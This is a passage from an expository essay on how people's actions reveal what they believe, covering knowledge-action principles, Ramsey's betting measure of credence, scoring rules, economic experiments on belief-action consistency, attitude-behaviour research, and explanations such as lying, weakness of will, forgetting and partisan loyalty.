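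The link between knowledge and action might instead concern how people ought to act. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. In one of their examples, Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads her friend Sarah down the wrong street. Sarah can fairly complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there.

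They also imagine someone with a ticket in a lottery of 10,000 tickets with a $5,000 prize. He reasons that he will lose, so he should sell the ticket for a cent. This reasoning is absurd even though he will almost certainly lose, and they say this is because he doesn't know he will lose. Another explanation is that the ticket is worth fifty cents on average.

If everyone obeyed the principle, acting on a claim would show that one knew it. But people like Hannah often break it. Brown also doubts that the principle is correct. She thinks the woman with the hacked timetable reasons perfectly well when she relies on the 12.20, although she doesn't know about it. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that the woman has a good excuse for breaking the principle. But she doesn't seem to need an excuse, since she checked the timetable and had no reason to distrust it.

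Hawthorne and Stanley also accept the converse, that if you know a claim and your choice depends on whether it is true, you may treat it as a reason for acting. The converse matters more for the word-deed test because it seems to support the complaint "if you really knew, you'd have gone ahead".

Brown tests the link between knowledge and action with the case of a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. A student who watched the examination sees her in the operating theatre, reading the patient's notes before she starts. He asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse answers that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate without checking because removing the wrong kidney would do such serious harm.

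The student has applied a word-deed test and drawn the wrong conclusion. To use invented numbers, if the surgeon's credence that it is the left kidney is 0.999 and checking takes a minute, she should check as long as removing the wrong kidney would be worse than losing a thousand minutes. Most of us would say that she knows which kidney it is and that she should still check. Hawthorne and Stanley can't explain the case this way, because on their theory whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 for her, so checking it would have no value.

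Hawthorne and Stanley have two other replies to cases of this kind. One is that knowledge depends on what is at stake, so the surgeon knew in the clinic but no longer knows in the theatre. Brown answers with a low-stakes bet. Liz knows that she was born in England, but it would be silly of her to risk £3 on it to win a million-millionth of a penny. Hawthorne and Stanley concede that high stakes can't explain cases like this.

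Their other reply is that someone who went ahead without checking would be acting correctly but showing a bad trait, one likely to cause a disaster another time. Brown objects that the trait is a fault only if such mistakes could easily happen, and that if they could, the surgeon is too close to error to count as knowing. This is a strong objection, though a defender could say that even a rare mistake matters when it means a patient loses a healthy kidney.

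Brown concludes that how sure someone needs to be before acting varies with the situation, and can be less or more than knowledge requires. So an onlooker can't treat every hesitation as a sign of ignorance. From the surgeon's pause, we can infer how much she minds being wrong, and perhaps that her credence is below 1.

### Reciting a rule and applying it

So far this section has discussed knowing that something is so. Ryle distinguished this from knowing how to do something, with chess as one example. A boy who can only recite the rules doesn't know how to play. Another boy may have picked up the game by watching and be unable to state a single rule, but he knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and objects when his opponent cheats.

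Ryle argued that knowing how to do something can't always come from consulting a rule first. People can apply a rule stupidly, for instance to the wrong case. If applying it well required consulting a second rule, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on, and they would never act. He thought a surgeon must learn many truths but also needs abilities that come only with practice.

The word-deed test mostly measures knowing how, because it shows whether someone can put a claim to use. It measures knowing that something is true only indirectly, and only if we have separately checked that the claim is true and that the person isn't right by luck. Brown's surgeon could know which kidney is diseased and still botch the operation because her hands are unsteady.

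The two kinds of knowledge are connected. Stanley and Williamson (2017) point out in *Skill* that knowing a fact often depends on having a skill. A taster, for instance, needs his skill with wine to know that a particular glass holds Bordeaux. If he performs no better than chance on other glasses, he was probably lucky with this one, even if he confidently ordered a case of it. For claims like his, testing performance helps show whether the person knows, because without the skill a correct answer would be a guess.

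When the claim is a rule, it helps to test judgement and performance separately. Suppose a learner driver in Britain correctly says that he must give way to traffic from the right at a roundabout, then pulls out in front of a car coming from that side. His instructor can show him a diagram and ask which car goes first. If he points to the correct car, he knows the rule and can apply it on paper, but needs practice at noticing the other car in time. If he points to the wrong one, he has learned the sentence without understanding what it requires. Language models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it may have a similar problem.

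## How can a degree of belief be read from choices?

To infer someone's degree of belief from a choice, such as the surgeon's second look at her notes, an onlooker has to separate how sure the person is from how much they mind being wrong. Ramsey proposed a way to do this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability".

### Bets, crossroads and thresholds

Ramsey started from the old method of measuring belief by offering bets. Suppose 60p is the most a woman will pay for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. At that price she stands to win 40p or lose 60p. If she weighs each outcome by how probable she thinks it is, the ticket is only just worth buying when 40 times her credence in rain equals 60 times her credence in no rain. That makes her credence in rain 0.6.

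Ordinary choices can reveal credences in the same way. In Ramsey's example, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields who could tell him whether it is. The less sure he is, the further he will walk to ask. Suppose the wrong road would add sixty minutes to his journey, and he would go up to twelve minutes out of his way to ask. Sixty minutes multiplied by his credence that he is on the wrong road must then equal twelve minutes, so that credence is 0.2 and his credence that he is on the right road is 0.8.

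The reasoning about the skater's short cut across the pond also gives a threshold for other actions. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to test a patient for a disease, and missing the disease would be twice as bad as a needless test. If her credence that the patient has the disease is p, the expected harm is 2p if she doesn't test and 1 − p if she does. Testing is better when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/3. In general, the threshold is the harm of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly failing to act.

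So a doctor who gives the disease a 40% chance should order the test. An onlooker who sees only that she orders it learns only that her credence is above 1/3. To find it more precisely, he would have to see how her choice changes as a false alarm becomes more or less bad relative to a missed disease. If she stops testing once a false alarm is more than two-thirds as bad as a missed disease, her credence is 0.4.

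### Different beliefs, same bets

These calculations assume that the onlooker knows how much each outcome matters to the person choosing. Suppose a man says that a horse has a 60% chance of winning, but refuses to bet £10 on it at even money. By his own estimate, he would have a 60% chance of winning £10 and a 40% chance of losing £10. He may still be sincere, because many people mind losing £10 more than they enjoy winning it. If losses matter 1.5 times as much to him as gains, the two sides balance, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If losses matter more than that, he should refuse the bet.

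Beliefs and values can be even harder to tell apart when the value of money depends on the event being bet on. For example, two farmers can each bet on a drought. The first has a credence of 0.6 in a drought, and money is worth the same to him whether or not one comes. The second has a credence of only 0.3, but a drought would ruin his crop, so an extra pound would be worth 3.5 times as much to him in a drought as in a wet year. For the first farmer, a pound won in a drought counts for 0.6 and a pound lost in a wet year counts for 0.4. For the second, the figures are 0.3 × 3.5, or 1.05, and 0.7. The ratio is 1.5 to 1 in both cases, so the farmers will accept and refuse the same small bets on the drought at any odds, and these bets can't show which farmer thinks a drought likely.

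Economists call this an identification problem, because more than one combination of beliefs and desires fits the same choices. Ramsey's solution was to measure values first, using gambles on something the person doesn't care about. Suppose a woman prefers a concert ticket to a paperback, but doesn't mind whether she gets the ticket on heads and the paperback on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads must then be one half. An observer can now use the coin to measure how much she values other things, on a scale where the paperback is worth 0 and a weekend away is worth 100. If she values a dinner exactly as much as a coin toss between those two, it is worth 50. A prize she values as much as a toss between the dinner and the weekend is worth 75. Suppose she is also indifferent between having that prize for certain and getting the weekend if her party wins the election and the paperback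 if it loses. Her credence that it will win is then 75/100, or 0.75.

She may enjoy the weekend more if her party has won. Ramsey dealt with this by treating outcomes as whole ways the world might go, so a weekend away after a victory and one after a defeat would have separate values. In principle this would also separate the farmers, but it would require offering them gambles in which a coin toss decides whether there is a drought, which nobody can do.

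### Is a credence just a betting rate?

According to the betting interpretation, which philosophers associate with Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a person's credence is the rate at which they would bet. This is a much stronger claim than saying that bets are evidence of credences. It resembles Bain's attempt to define belief as readiness to act, except that it yields a number.

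Ramsey saw problems with using money bets as a measure. An extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people love or hate gambling, and being offered a bet may change someone's opinion. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raise similar objections in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007). Someone who thinks gambling is wrong may refuse every bet but still think rain is more likely than snow. Someone else may bet at misleading odds to hide what she thinks. Their betting changes while their degrees of belief stay the same, so the two can't be the same thing.

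Eriksson and Hájek also object to the broader view that credences are whatever best explains a person's preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has freed himself from all preferences but still thinks it will probably rain. A defender can answer that the monk's credence is the one that would guide him if he started to care. But while he doesn't care, we can't tell from his choices which credence that is. They conclude that credence should be a basic concept in theories of rational belief and choice, not defined in terms of betting or preference.

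Another objection applies even to people who care about money and enjoy a bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that the credence relevant to a bet may differ from the credence we want to measure. Someone considering a bet on a claim cares how likely the claim would be if she took the bet, given that she has the chance to. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that she won't gamble this month. She would be foolish to stake even a penny on it, because placing the bet is gambling and would make her lose. The offer can also be evidence about the claim. If a stranger at a racecourse is eager to bet against your horse, he may know something that makes it less likely to win.

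In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript from 1929, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of probability. He now treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, meaning the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. On this later reading, the woman's 0.75 is the number that makes her choices fit that theory, and it needn't measure a feeling of confidence.

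Bets are still useful evidence of what someone believes. The puritan and the monk are special cases, and an experimenter can often find out whether a subject is like either of them. But the objections do mean that someone can bet at odds that don't match her stated credence and still have that credence.

### Paying people to state what they think

To compare stated beliefs with choices, experimenters need people to report their credences carefully. They commonly use a proper scoring rule, a formula that sets a person's payment based on the probability they stated and what then happened. Under such a rule, people expect to earn the most by reporting their true credence.

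In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) used a rule of this kind to pay players for forecasting whether their opponent would choose Red or Green. Players started each forecast with 10 cents. If a player gave Red a probability of r, they lost 10 × (1 − r)² cents when the opponent chose Red and 10 × r² cents when the opponent chose Green.

Suppose a player's true credence in Red is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.9 cents with probability 0.7 and 4.9 cents with probability 0.3. Her expected loss is 2.1 cents, so she expects to keep 7.9 of her 10 cents. If she reports 1, she loses nothing when Red comes up but all 10 cents when Green does, so she expects to keep 7. If she reports 0.5, she keeps 7.5 whatever happens. For any credence p and report r, the expected loss is 10 × [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²], which is smallest when r equals p.

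The incentive to report exactly 0.7 is weak, since reporting 0.6 or 0.8 instead costs her only a tenth of a cent on average. Someone who dislikes risk may also prefer the guaranteed 7.5 cents. Nyarko and Schotter found little sign that their players did this.

Some experimenters use the score to set the player's chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of paying her the score in money. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, used this version with a €7 prize. This leaves no medium-sized payment for a cautious person to prefer, and anyone who wants a better chance of the prize should report honestly.

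Even this rule wouldn't lead the second farmer to report his credence of 0.3. The prize would be worth 3.5 times as much to him in a drought, so his best report would be 0.6. This is one reason questions about a stranger's choice between colours or boxes are useful in the laboratory. Most people have no reason to care about the answer except for the money they can win.

An experimenter could offer the man who refused to bet on the horse the same even-money bet on drawing a red ball from a bag of sixty red balls and forty white ones. If he refuses that too, his dislike of losing probably explains both refusals. If he takes it, his refusal to bet on the horse is stronger evidence that he is less confident than the 60% he stated, though not conclusive, because many people prefer to bet on known chances.

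Paying for beliefs and choices separately also helps. If both payments depended on the same event, a player could use her stated belief as insurance, by forecasting whatever would make her chosen action lose. Wolff and Folli avoided this by paying for the choice in one randomly selected round and for the forecast in another.

Asking people to state their beliefs may change how they choose. In *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, Rutstrom and Wilcox found this effect in a repeated game where one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. It appeared only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were strongly lopsided. Nyarko and Schotter, who ran their game both with and without belief questions, concluded that asking didn't seem to focus players on their stated beliefs.

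### Do people choose by the probabilities they state?

In Nyarko and Schotter's main experiment, 28 New York University students played sixty rounds in fixed pairs. In each round, each player chose Green or Red. The first player earned 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 if the colours differed. The second player earned the rest of 8 points, so he wanted the colours to differ. Before choosing, each player wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to pick each colour. The first player should choose Green if she thinks her opponent's chance of choosing Green is above 0.4. At 0.4, she can expect 4.2 points from either colour.

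Players chose the best response to their stated beliefs, meaning the option with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs, about 75% of the time. Random choices would have matched 50% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated what players would have chosen if they had expected opponents to repeat their last move or to follow the average of their past moves. Each of these predictions matched only about 55% of the choices. Stated beliefs therefore predicted players' own moves much better than either assumption based on opponents' past moves.

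Players' stated beliefs did not predict the opponent better than the average of the opponent's past moves. Players earned $4.26 on average from their forecasts, but would have earned $4.43 by reporting that average. So some players may have picked a colour first, for other reasons, and then written down a belief to justify it. Their stated beliefs would then match their choices without having guided them. Nyarko and Schotter argue that players weren't secretly following the opponent's average, since many choices fitted the stated belief and not the average. But players could still have been following some other rule.

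Players did worse in one-off games with more options. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-person games with three options for each player and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, players did not choose the best response to their own stated belief in almost half of the games. Wolff and Folli put the success rate at 52%, or 59% when players stated their beliefs before choosing.

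A statistical test that allowed for noisy decisions still rejected consistency between actions and stated beliefs, so Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker don't attribute the mismatch to carelessness alone. They think people saw the games differently in the two tasks, and that their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. For instance, a player might choose the option with the best average payoff, as if her opponent were picking at random, but predict a shrewd move when asked what he will do. The question would make her think about him in a way she hadn't when she chose.

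*Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) found more agreement in ten games of the same size. The players weren't economists, and 67.2% of their choices were best responses to their stated beliefs. Rey-Biel discusses several factors that may affect how well such models predict play, including risk aversion and concern for the other player or for the total that both players earn. Someone who gives up a point so that her opponent can gain four may be acting on her stated belief, but her choice is counted as inconsistent because best responses are calculated as if she wanted only her own points.

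In each of the 24 rounds of Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 participants chose one of four labelled boxes. A participant won €7 if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different box. The best choice was therefore the box the participant thought the other person was least likely to have picked. This is easy to work out, and participants had no opponent they might want to help. When their stated beliefs made a single box the best choice, participants chose it 68% of the time.

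These rates aren't directly comparable, because a random choice is more likely to match the stated belief when there are two options than when there are four. The last column of the table below corrects for this by giving the share of choices that would have to follow the stated belief to produce the observed rate if the rest were random.

| Study | Options | Choices that fit the stated belief | Expected from random choice | Share following the belief if the rest are random |
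|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 58% |

The correction is crude, since people's mistakes are rarely random, but after it the 75% in the first study no longer looks better than the 68% in the last. People in these experiments clearly used something like the beliefs they stated, but they often departed from them, with money at stake and a choice to make within minutes. This matters when researchers run similar tests on language models. The speaker in Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, makes the point that people's reported beliefs don't necessarily explain their decisions either.

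### Asking again after seven seconds

Wolff and Folli suspected that people are inconsistent partly because they have no single credence to report. In their example, you bet on your football team when you feel its chances are 60%. On the way home you think about an injured striker and put them at 33%, though you have learned nothing new. Wolff and Folli suggest that people have a range of possible probabilities and draw one from it each time they act or answer a question. The range is very narrow for a fair coin and wide for the football match.

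This could make people look less consistent than they are. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and each draw has a one-in-five chance of favouring the wrong one, judged by her own average belief. Her choice and her report will agree if both draws favour the right option or both favour the wrong one, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. An observer would therefore find that her words and actions agree only 68% of the time, although each fits her average belief 80% of the time.

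To test the idea, Wolff and Folli had another 58 people choose a box and state their beliefs in six rounds. Seven seconds after each statement, they asked for the probabilities again without giving any new information. Of the 58 people, 43 named a different box as the least likely in at least two rounds, and 30 did so in at least three. In the question, the researchers mentioned an interest in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs. But that wouldn't easily explain why people whose first statement matched their choice were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box again.

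Wolff and Folli showed participants in the main experiment up to 360 of the earlier choices, but this had almost no effect on the average rate of consistency. Consistency tended to rise with more information when that information agreed with the participant's stated belief, and to fall when it didn't. Wolff and Folli think that information contradicting someone's first idea makes her less sure of it without quite replacing it. Participants were also more consistent when their stated probabilities made one box clearly the best, so part of the inconsistency came from choices where another box was almost as good.

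In a third experiment, people were more likely to act on their stated probabilities when they felt surer of them than usual, but only by about 4 percentage points for a typical rise in certainty. Under a rule set in advance, that analysis excluded 30 of the 110 participants because, in at least half of the rounds, they had chosen the box they called most likely, which was the worst choice available. They may have misunderstood the game, in which case their mismatches are weak evidence about whether they believed their forecasts.

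A person who draws a new probability each time she states a belief or makes a choice may sincerely state one probability and act on another a moment later. An experimenter who asks only once can't tell whether she did this or ignored a stable belief, so it makes sense to ask more than once and compare her choices with the spread of her answers.

### Investors who don't trade

A player in these games has to choose in every round, but outside the laboratory people can put off acting on their beliefs. In "Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios" (2021), Stefano Giglio and co-authors repeatedly surveyed clients of the American investment company Vanguard about the returns they expected from shares, and compared the answers with what the same people owned and traded.

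Investors who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolios in them. In a textbook model, the best fraction of a portfolio to hold in shares is their expected return above that of a safe asset, divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. With a risk aversion of 4 and a standard deviation of 20% in annual returns (a variance of 0.04), an extra percentage point of expected return should raise that fraction by 0.01 ÷ (4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points. Other reasonable assumptions change this figure but still leave it far above 0.7.

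The link was stronger among investors who paid more attention to their portfolios, traded more often or were more confident in their forecasts. Changes in an investor's beliefs did little to predict when she would trade, but when she did trade, they helped to predict whether she bought or sold shares, and how much. So if an investor says that shares will do well and leaves her account alone for a year, she may not have looked at it. Her next trade is better evidence of what she believes than the months without one.

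## When people act against what they say, did they believe it?

An investor who expects shares to do well but never logs in to her account hasn't contradicted her forecast. Other people do the opposite of what they say. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1930s, mostly by asking people about their attitudes (how favourably they view something) and then watching what they do.

### The innkeepers who wrote back

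In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, drove around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was common, and the law barred most of them from immigrating. LaPiere reported in "Attitudes vs. Actions" (1934) that he and the couple visited 251 hotels, tourist camps and restaurants, and that only one turned them away. About six months later he wrote to ask each place whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

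The innkeepers may still have meant what they wrote. Dillehay objected in 1973 that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple (cited in Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*). About half of the establishments never replied. The letter also asked about Chinese people in general, while the clerk at the desk saw two pleasant, well-dressed customers, usually with a white professor. An owner could have meant his "no" when he wrote it and wrongly predicted what he would do when the couple stood in front of him with their luggage.

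Ajzen and colleagues describe a similar study from 2012. Bed-and-breakfast owners declined or ignored emails about a honeymoon booking more often when the writer was a man in a same-sex relationship than when he was in a heterosexual one. When the researchers telephoned a different group of owners, all of them accepted. Because the two groups were different, the study can't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but it suggests that people find it easier to refuse at a distance.

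Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that psychologists have misread LaPiere. In their view, he took a true attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and he found a gap between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes LaPiere's complaint that attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Like Bain, LaPiere trusted deeds over words. On his view, the innkeepers' letters were bad evidence of their attitudes.

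### Matching the question to the act

Other researchers soon tested whether individuals' attitudes matched their behaviour. In a 1937 study, Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes barely correlated with how much they cheated. By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared what people said with what they did. Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He doubted that people had stable attitudes at all.

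A correlation of 0 means that knowing someone's attitude doesn't help to predict the action, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the action perfectly. If half of a group favours an action and half of the group performs it, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of those in favour perform it, compared with 35% of the others.

Many of the early studies measured people's attitudes to one thing and their behaviour towards another. In one, researchers measured white participants' attitudes to African Americans. They used these attitudes to predict whether the participants would sign a petition for longer library hours after watching a black or white person sign or refuse. Willingness to sign would depend on many other things, such as how much someone used the library.

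Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, showed how much the match between attitudes and behaviour depends on the question asked. They asked women about their attitudes at four levels of detail and then found out who used the contraceptive pill over the next two years.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
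| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills in the next two years | 0.57 |

A woman can approve of birth control but not take the pill, because she uses another method or wants a baby. Someone who knew only that she approves of birth control and doesn't take the pill might accuse her of not living by her opinions, but she never said she would take it.

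Observers can also keep the general question and look at more behaviours. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and about 100 religious behaviours. The attitudes usually predicted any single behaviour poorly, but their correlations with the total across all 100 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. One person who thinks well of the church may give it money, while another organises the picnic. This fits Schwitzgebel's idea that a believer has to match enough of a pattern of dispositions, no single one of which is necessary. It also means that one missing act is usually weak evidence against a general conviction.

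*Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour. Eight of the studies compared questions about the action itself with questions about general attitudes, keeping everything else the same. The average correlation was 0.54 for attitudes to the action and 0.13 for general attitudes. In the group described above, the first corresponds to 77% against 23%, and the second to about 57% against 43%. Attitudes predicted actions better when people were certain of them, held them steadily or had direct experience of the subject. Correlations were also higher in studies that relied on people's own reports of what they had done, perhaps partly because people who want to look consistent can adjust both answers.

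In most of these studies, people had formed their attitudes long before the research began, so past behaviour might have shaped both the attitude and the action. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, therefore analysed only experiments in which people formed an attitude to something new to them, such as a puzzle or a proposed university exam. Across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, the average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.52. It was 0.54 when people stated the attitude and acted either both in public or both in private, and 0.37 when one was public and the other private. Most participants were students in laboratories, and in 44% of the conditions the researchers measured the behaviour straight after the attitude, so the correlation may well be weaker in daily life.

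Glasman and Albarracín also found that the correlation was higher among people who had received information on only one side of the question (0.55) than among those who had received both sides (0.43). They attribute this to the stability of the attitudes. Someone who has heard only good things about a product will probably still like it when she has to choose, while someone who has heard good and bad may have the bad in mind by then. So close agreement between words and deeds isn't a sign that someone has thought the matter through.

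People's plans can change before they act on them. In research on condom use that Ajzen and colleagues cite, the correlation between what people intended and what they did was 0.60 after a month but 0.12 after a year. In another study, undergraduates said twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to work over the winter holiday. The correlation between how much they intended to work and how much they reported working was 0.58 for those whose intentions had stayed fairly stable and 0.08 for the rest. Many of the students whose intentions were less stable probably meant what they said and later changed their minds.

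Social pressure and practical obstacles can also keep people from acting on their beliefs. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace et al., 2005) combined 797 studies and showed that attitudes predicted behaviour less well when people felt more social pressure to act or found the action harder. The average correlation was 0.41 when pressure and difficulty were both average.

These attitude studies mostly measure whether people like something or intend to do it, and much less often whether they think a statement is true. Since actions also depend on what people want, we should expect a low correlation between a factual belief and an action even if everyone is sincere. Betting experiments come closer to testing factual beliefs because the experimenter sets what each outcome is worth. An observer can still learn from the attitude studies to match the question to the act, look at more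 than one act, and ask again if much time has passed.

### Lying

When people act against what they say, the simplest explanation is that they are lying. A liar wants others to believe his claim, so he should stop acting on it when he thinks nobody can connect his behaviour to it. Suppose an investor recommends a share while selling his own. If he is lying, he will sell through an account that his clients can't see, and he may tell his wife to sell too. If he believes the share will rise but needs the money for a house, he has no reason to hide the sale and will probably be sorry to miss the gain.

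Psychologists once hoped to explain the weak link between attitudes and actions by showing that people gave answers that made them look good. To find people's real attitudes, they disguised the purpose of their questions, measured physical responses such as sweating and pupil size, or wired participants to a machine that the participants thought could detect what they really believed. According to Ajzen and colleagues, the few studies that tested disguised measures found that they predicted behaviour worse than plain questions did. Several of the disguised measures were unreliable, so this doesn't prove that people answered honestly, but it also doesn't support the idea that lying explains most of the gap between what people say and what they do.

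A lie is the clearest case in which a mismatch between words and behaviour counts against the speaker's sincerity, since the speaker believes something else or has no view.

### Weakness of will

A doctor may sincerely tell her patients that smoking kills and then go outside for a cigarette. Philosophers use the term weakness of will, or akrasia, for freely doing what you judge to be worse. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this ever happens. He argues that when someone chooses the worse option, a pleasure looks bigger than it is because it is near, so at that moment she doesn't know that her choice is worse. He is applying an early form of the word-deed test to knowledge.

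Aristotle thought that Socrates contradicted what everyone can see, but he agreed with part of the argument. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares people overcome by desire to people who are asleep, mad or drunk, who have knowledge in one sense but can't use it. Their ability to say the right things proves little, since a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles, and a beginner can string together the sentences of a science he doesn't yet understand. So for Aristotle, what the doctor says about smoking while she lights up is weak evidence that she can use her knowledge at that moment.

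The doctor's smoking bears differently on her belief that smoking causes cancer and her belief that she would do better not to have this cigarette. Her craving is enough to explain why she smokes even if she is certain about cancer, so her smoking is little evidence that she doubts the link. It casts more doubt on her belief about what she should do, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can fully hold such a belief and freely act against it. Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that someone can judge that everything she has considered counts against smoking a cigarette without concluding that it is better not to smoke it, which is the conclusion she would act on.

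The doctor's behaviour when she isn't craving a cigarette is better evidence. If she believes smoking is killing her, she may throw away the packet, avoid the friends she smokes with, or pay for a course to help her quit. In "Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is" (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman describe an unusually strict commitment they offered smokers in the Philippines, a savings account the smokers would forfeit if a urine test after six months found nicotine. About 11% signed up. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

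Those who signed up risked their own money to stop themselves from smoking when they expected to want to. This is hard to explain if they didn't think smoking was bad for them. The other 89% may have believed it just as firmly but doubted they could quit, in which case keeping their money out of the account was sensible.

### Forgetting

People can also act against what they say they believe because they forget it, but a reminder at the right moment should fix that, as it does for Ben and the closed bridge. A smoker can read the warning on the packet while taking out a cigarette. She already has the fact in mind, so another reminder is unlikely to help much.

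Planning a time and place can serve as a reminder. In a 1997 study by Sheina Orbell, Sarah Hodgkins and Paschal Sheeran, women said whether they intended to examine their breasts for lumps in the next month, and some also wrote down when and where they would do it. Among women with a strong intention, all who made this plan reported doing the examination, compared with 53% of those who didn't. The women who planned had received no new evidence about cancer, so the others' failure to do the examination doesn't show that they thought it was pointless.

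A person who forgets to act on a belief but does so when reminded still held the belief, at least as stored information. If someone agrees with each reminder, has the time and means to act, and still does nothing, forgetting does not explain the inaction.

### Saying it for the team

People sometimes make a factual claim to show whose side they are on. Unlike liars, they may not be trying to deceive anyone, since their listeners may understand what they are doing. A football fan who says his team is the best in the country is expressing loyalty rather than making a forecast, and he may bet on another club.

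In surveys, American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. "Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics" (Bullock et al., 2015) tested how much of this gap would remain if people had a reason to be accurate. In the first experiment, correct answers improved a participant's chance of winning a gift card, which reduced the gap by about 55%. In the second, a small payment for each correct answer reduced it by about 60%. Adding a smaller payment for answering "don't know" increased the reduction to about 80%.

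Paying people for "don't know" answers shows that many had no firm belief to report. Suppose, for example, that a correct answer earns 50 cents and "don't know" earns 20. Someone who only wants the money should give an answer if she thinks it has more than a 40% chance of being correct, and otherwise say "don't know". So a Republican who blames a Democratic president when no money is at stake, but says "don't know" under this payment scheme, was probably guessing out of party loyalty rather than hiding the correct answer.

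The payments may also have led some people to think harder about the question, not just to answer more honestly. Others may have given the official figure, despite distrusting it, because they expected the researchers to pay for it. Their unpaid answers would have been the sincere ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of the disagreement was pretence.

In January 2017, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs of crowds in Washington and asked which had more people. One was from Trump's inauguration and the other, with far more people in it, was from Barack Obama's in 2009. "Misinformation or Expressive Responding?" (2018) reports that 15% of Trump voters chose the picture of Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. Trump voters are very unlikely to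 have misread the pictures so much more often than other people, so most of the 15% were probably supporting Trump against press reports that his crowd was small.

They asked another group of people which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 8% of Clinton voters. A Trump voter could have given the wrong answer sincerely if he believed that Trump had drawn the bigger crowd and inferred that the fuller photograph was his. Of the Trump voters asked to compare the crowd sizes, 85% answered correctly, although the answer was awkward for their side.

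Other studies suggest that people pretend to believe things out of party loyalty less often than the first results imply. Adam Berinsky's "Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?" (2018) reports several experiments meant to discourage such pretence. He asked Republicans whether Obama was a Muslim, and Democrats whether people in the federal government had known about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. None of his methods changed the answers much, and he concluded that most people who endorsed these rumours believed them. Questions about unemployment may be different, because they ask people to guess a figure, while people who repeat a rumour have often heard a story that supports it.

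In 2016 a false story spread that powerful Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a pizzeria in Washington. One man believed it enough to go there with a rifle and look for the children. The psychologist Hugo Mercier points out that others who said they believed the story left the restaurant a one-star review. Most people wouldn't respond that way if they thought children were being held captive there. Some of the reviewers may have feared arrest or thought the police were part of the plot, but then they probably wouldn't have expected a bad review to help.

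To tell loyalty from lying or forgetting, an observer should give the person more to lose by being wrong and nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. If the person's answer changes, the original statement was at least partly a show of support. If it doesn't, the belief is sincere, though loyalty may still have led the person to it.

### Beliefs for Sunday

In surveys, people may give up an answer that expresses loyalty when offered a few cents. People often keep professing a religion despite much greater sacrifices, and build their lives around it, yet some of what they profess seems to guide their conduct only in certain settings. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues in "Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief" (2014) that many of these professions express a different attitude from ordinary belief. He calls this attitude "religious credence", where "credence" does not mean a degree of belief.

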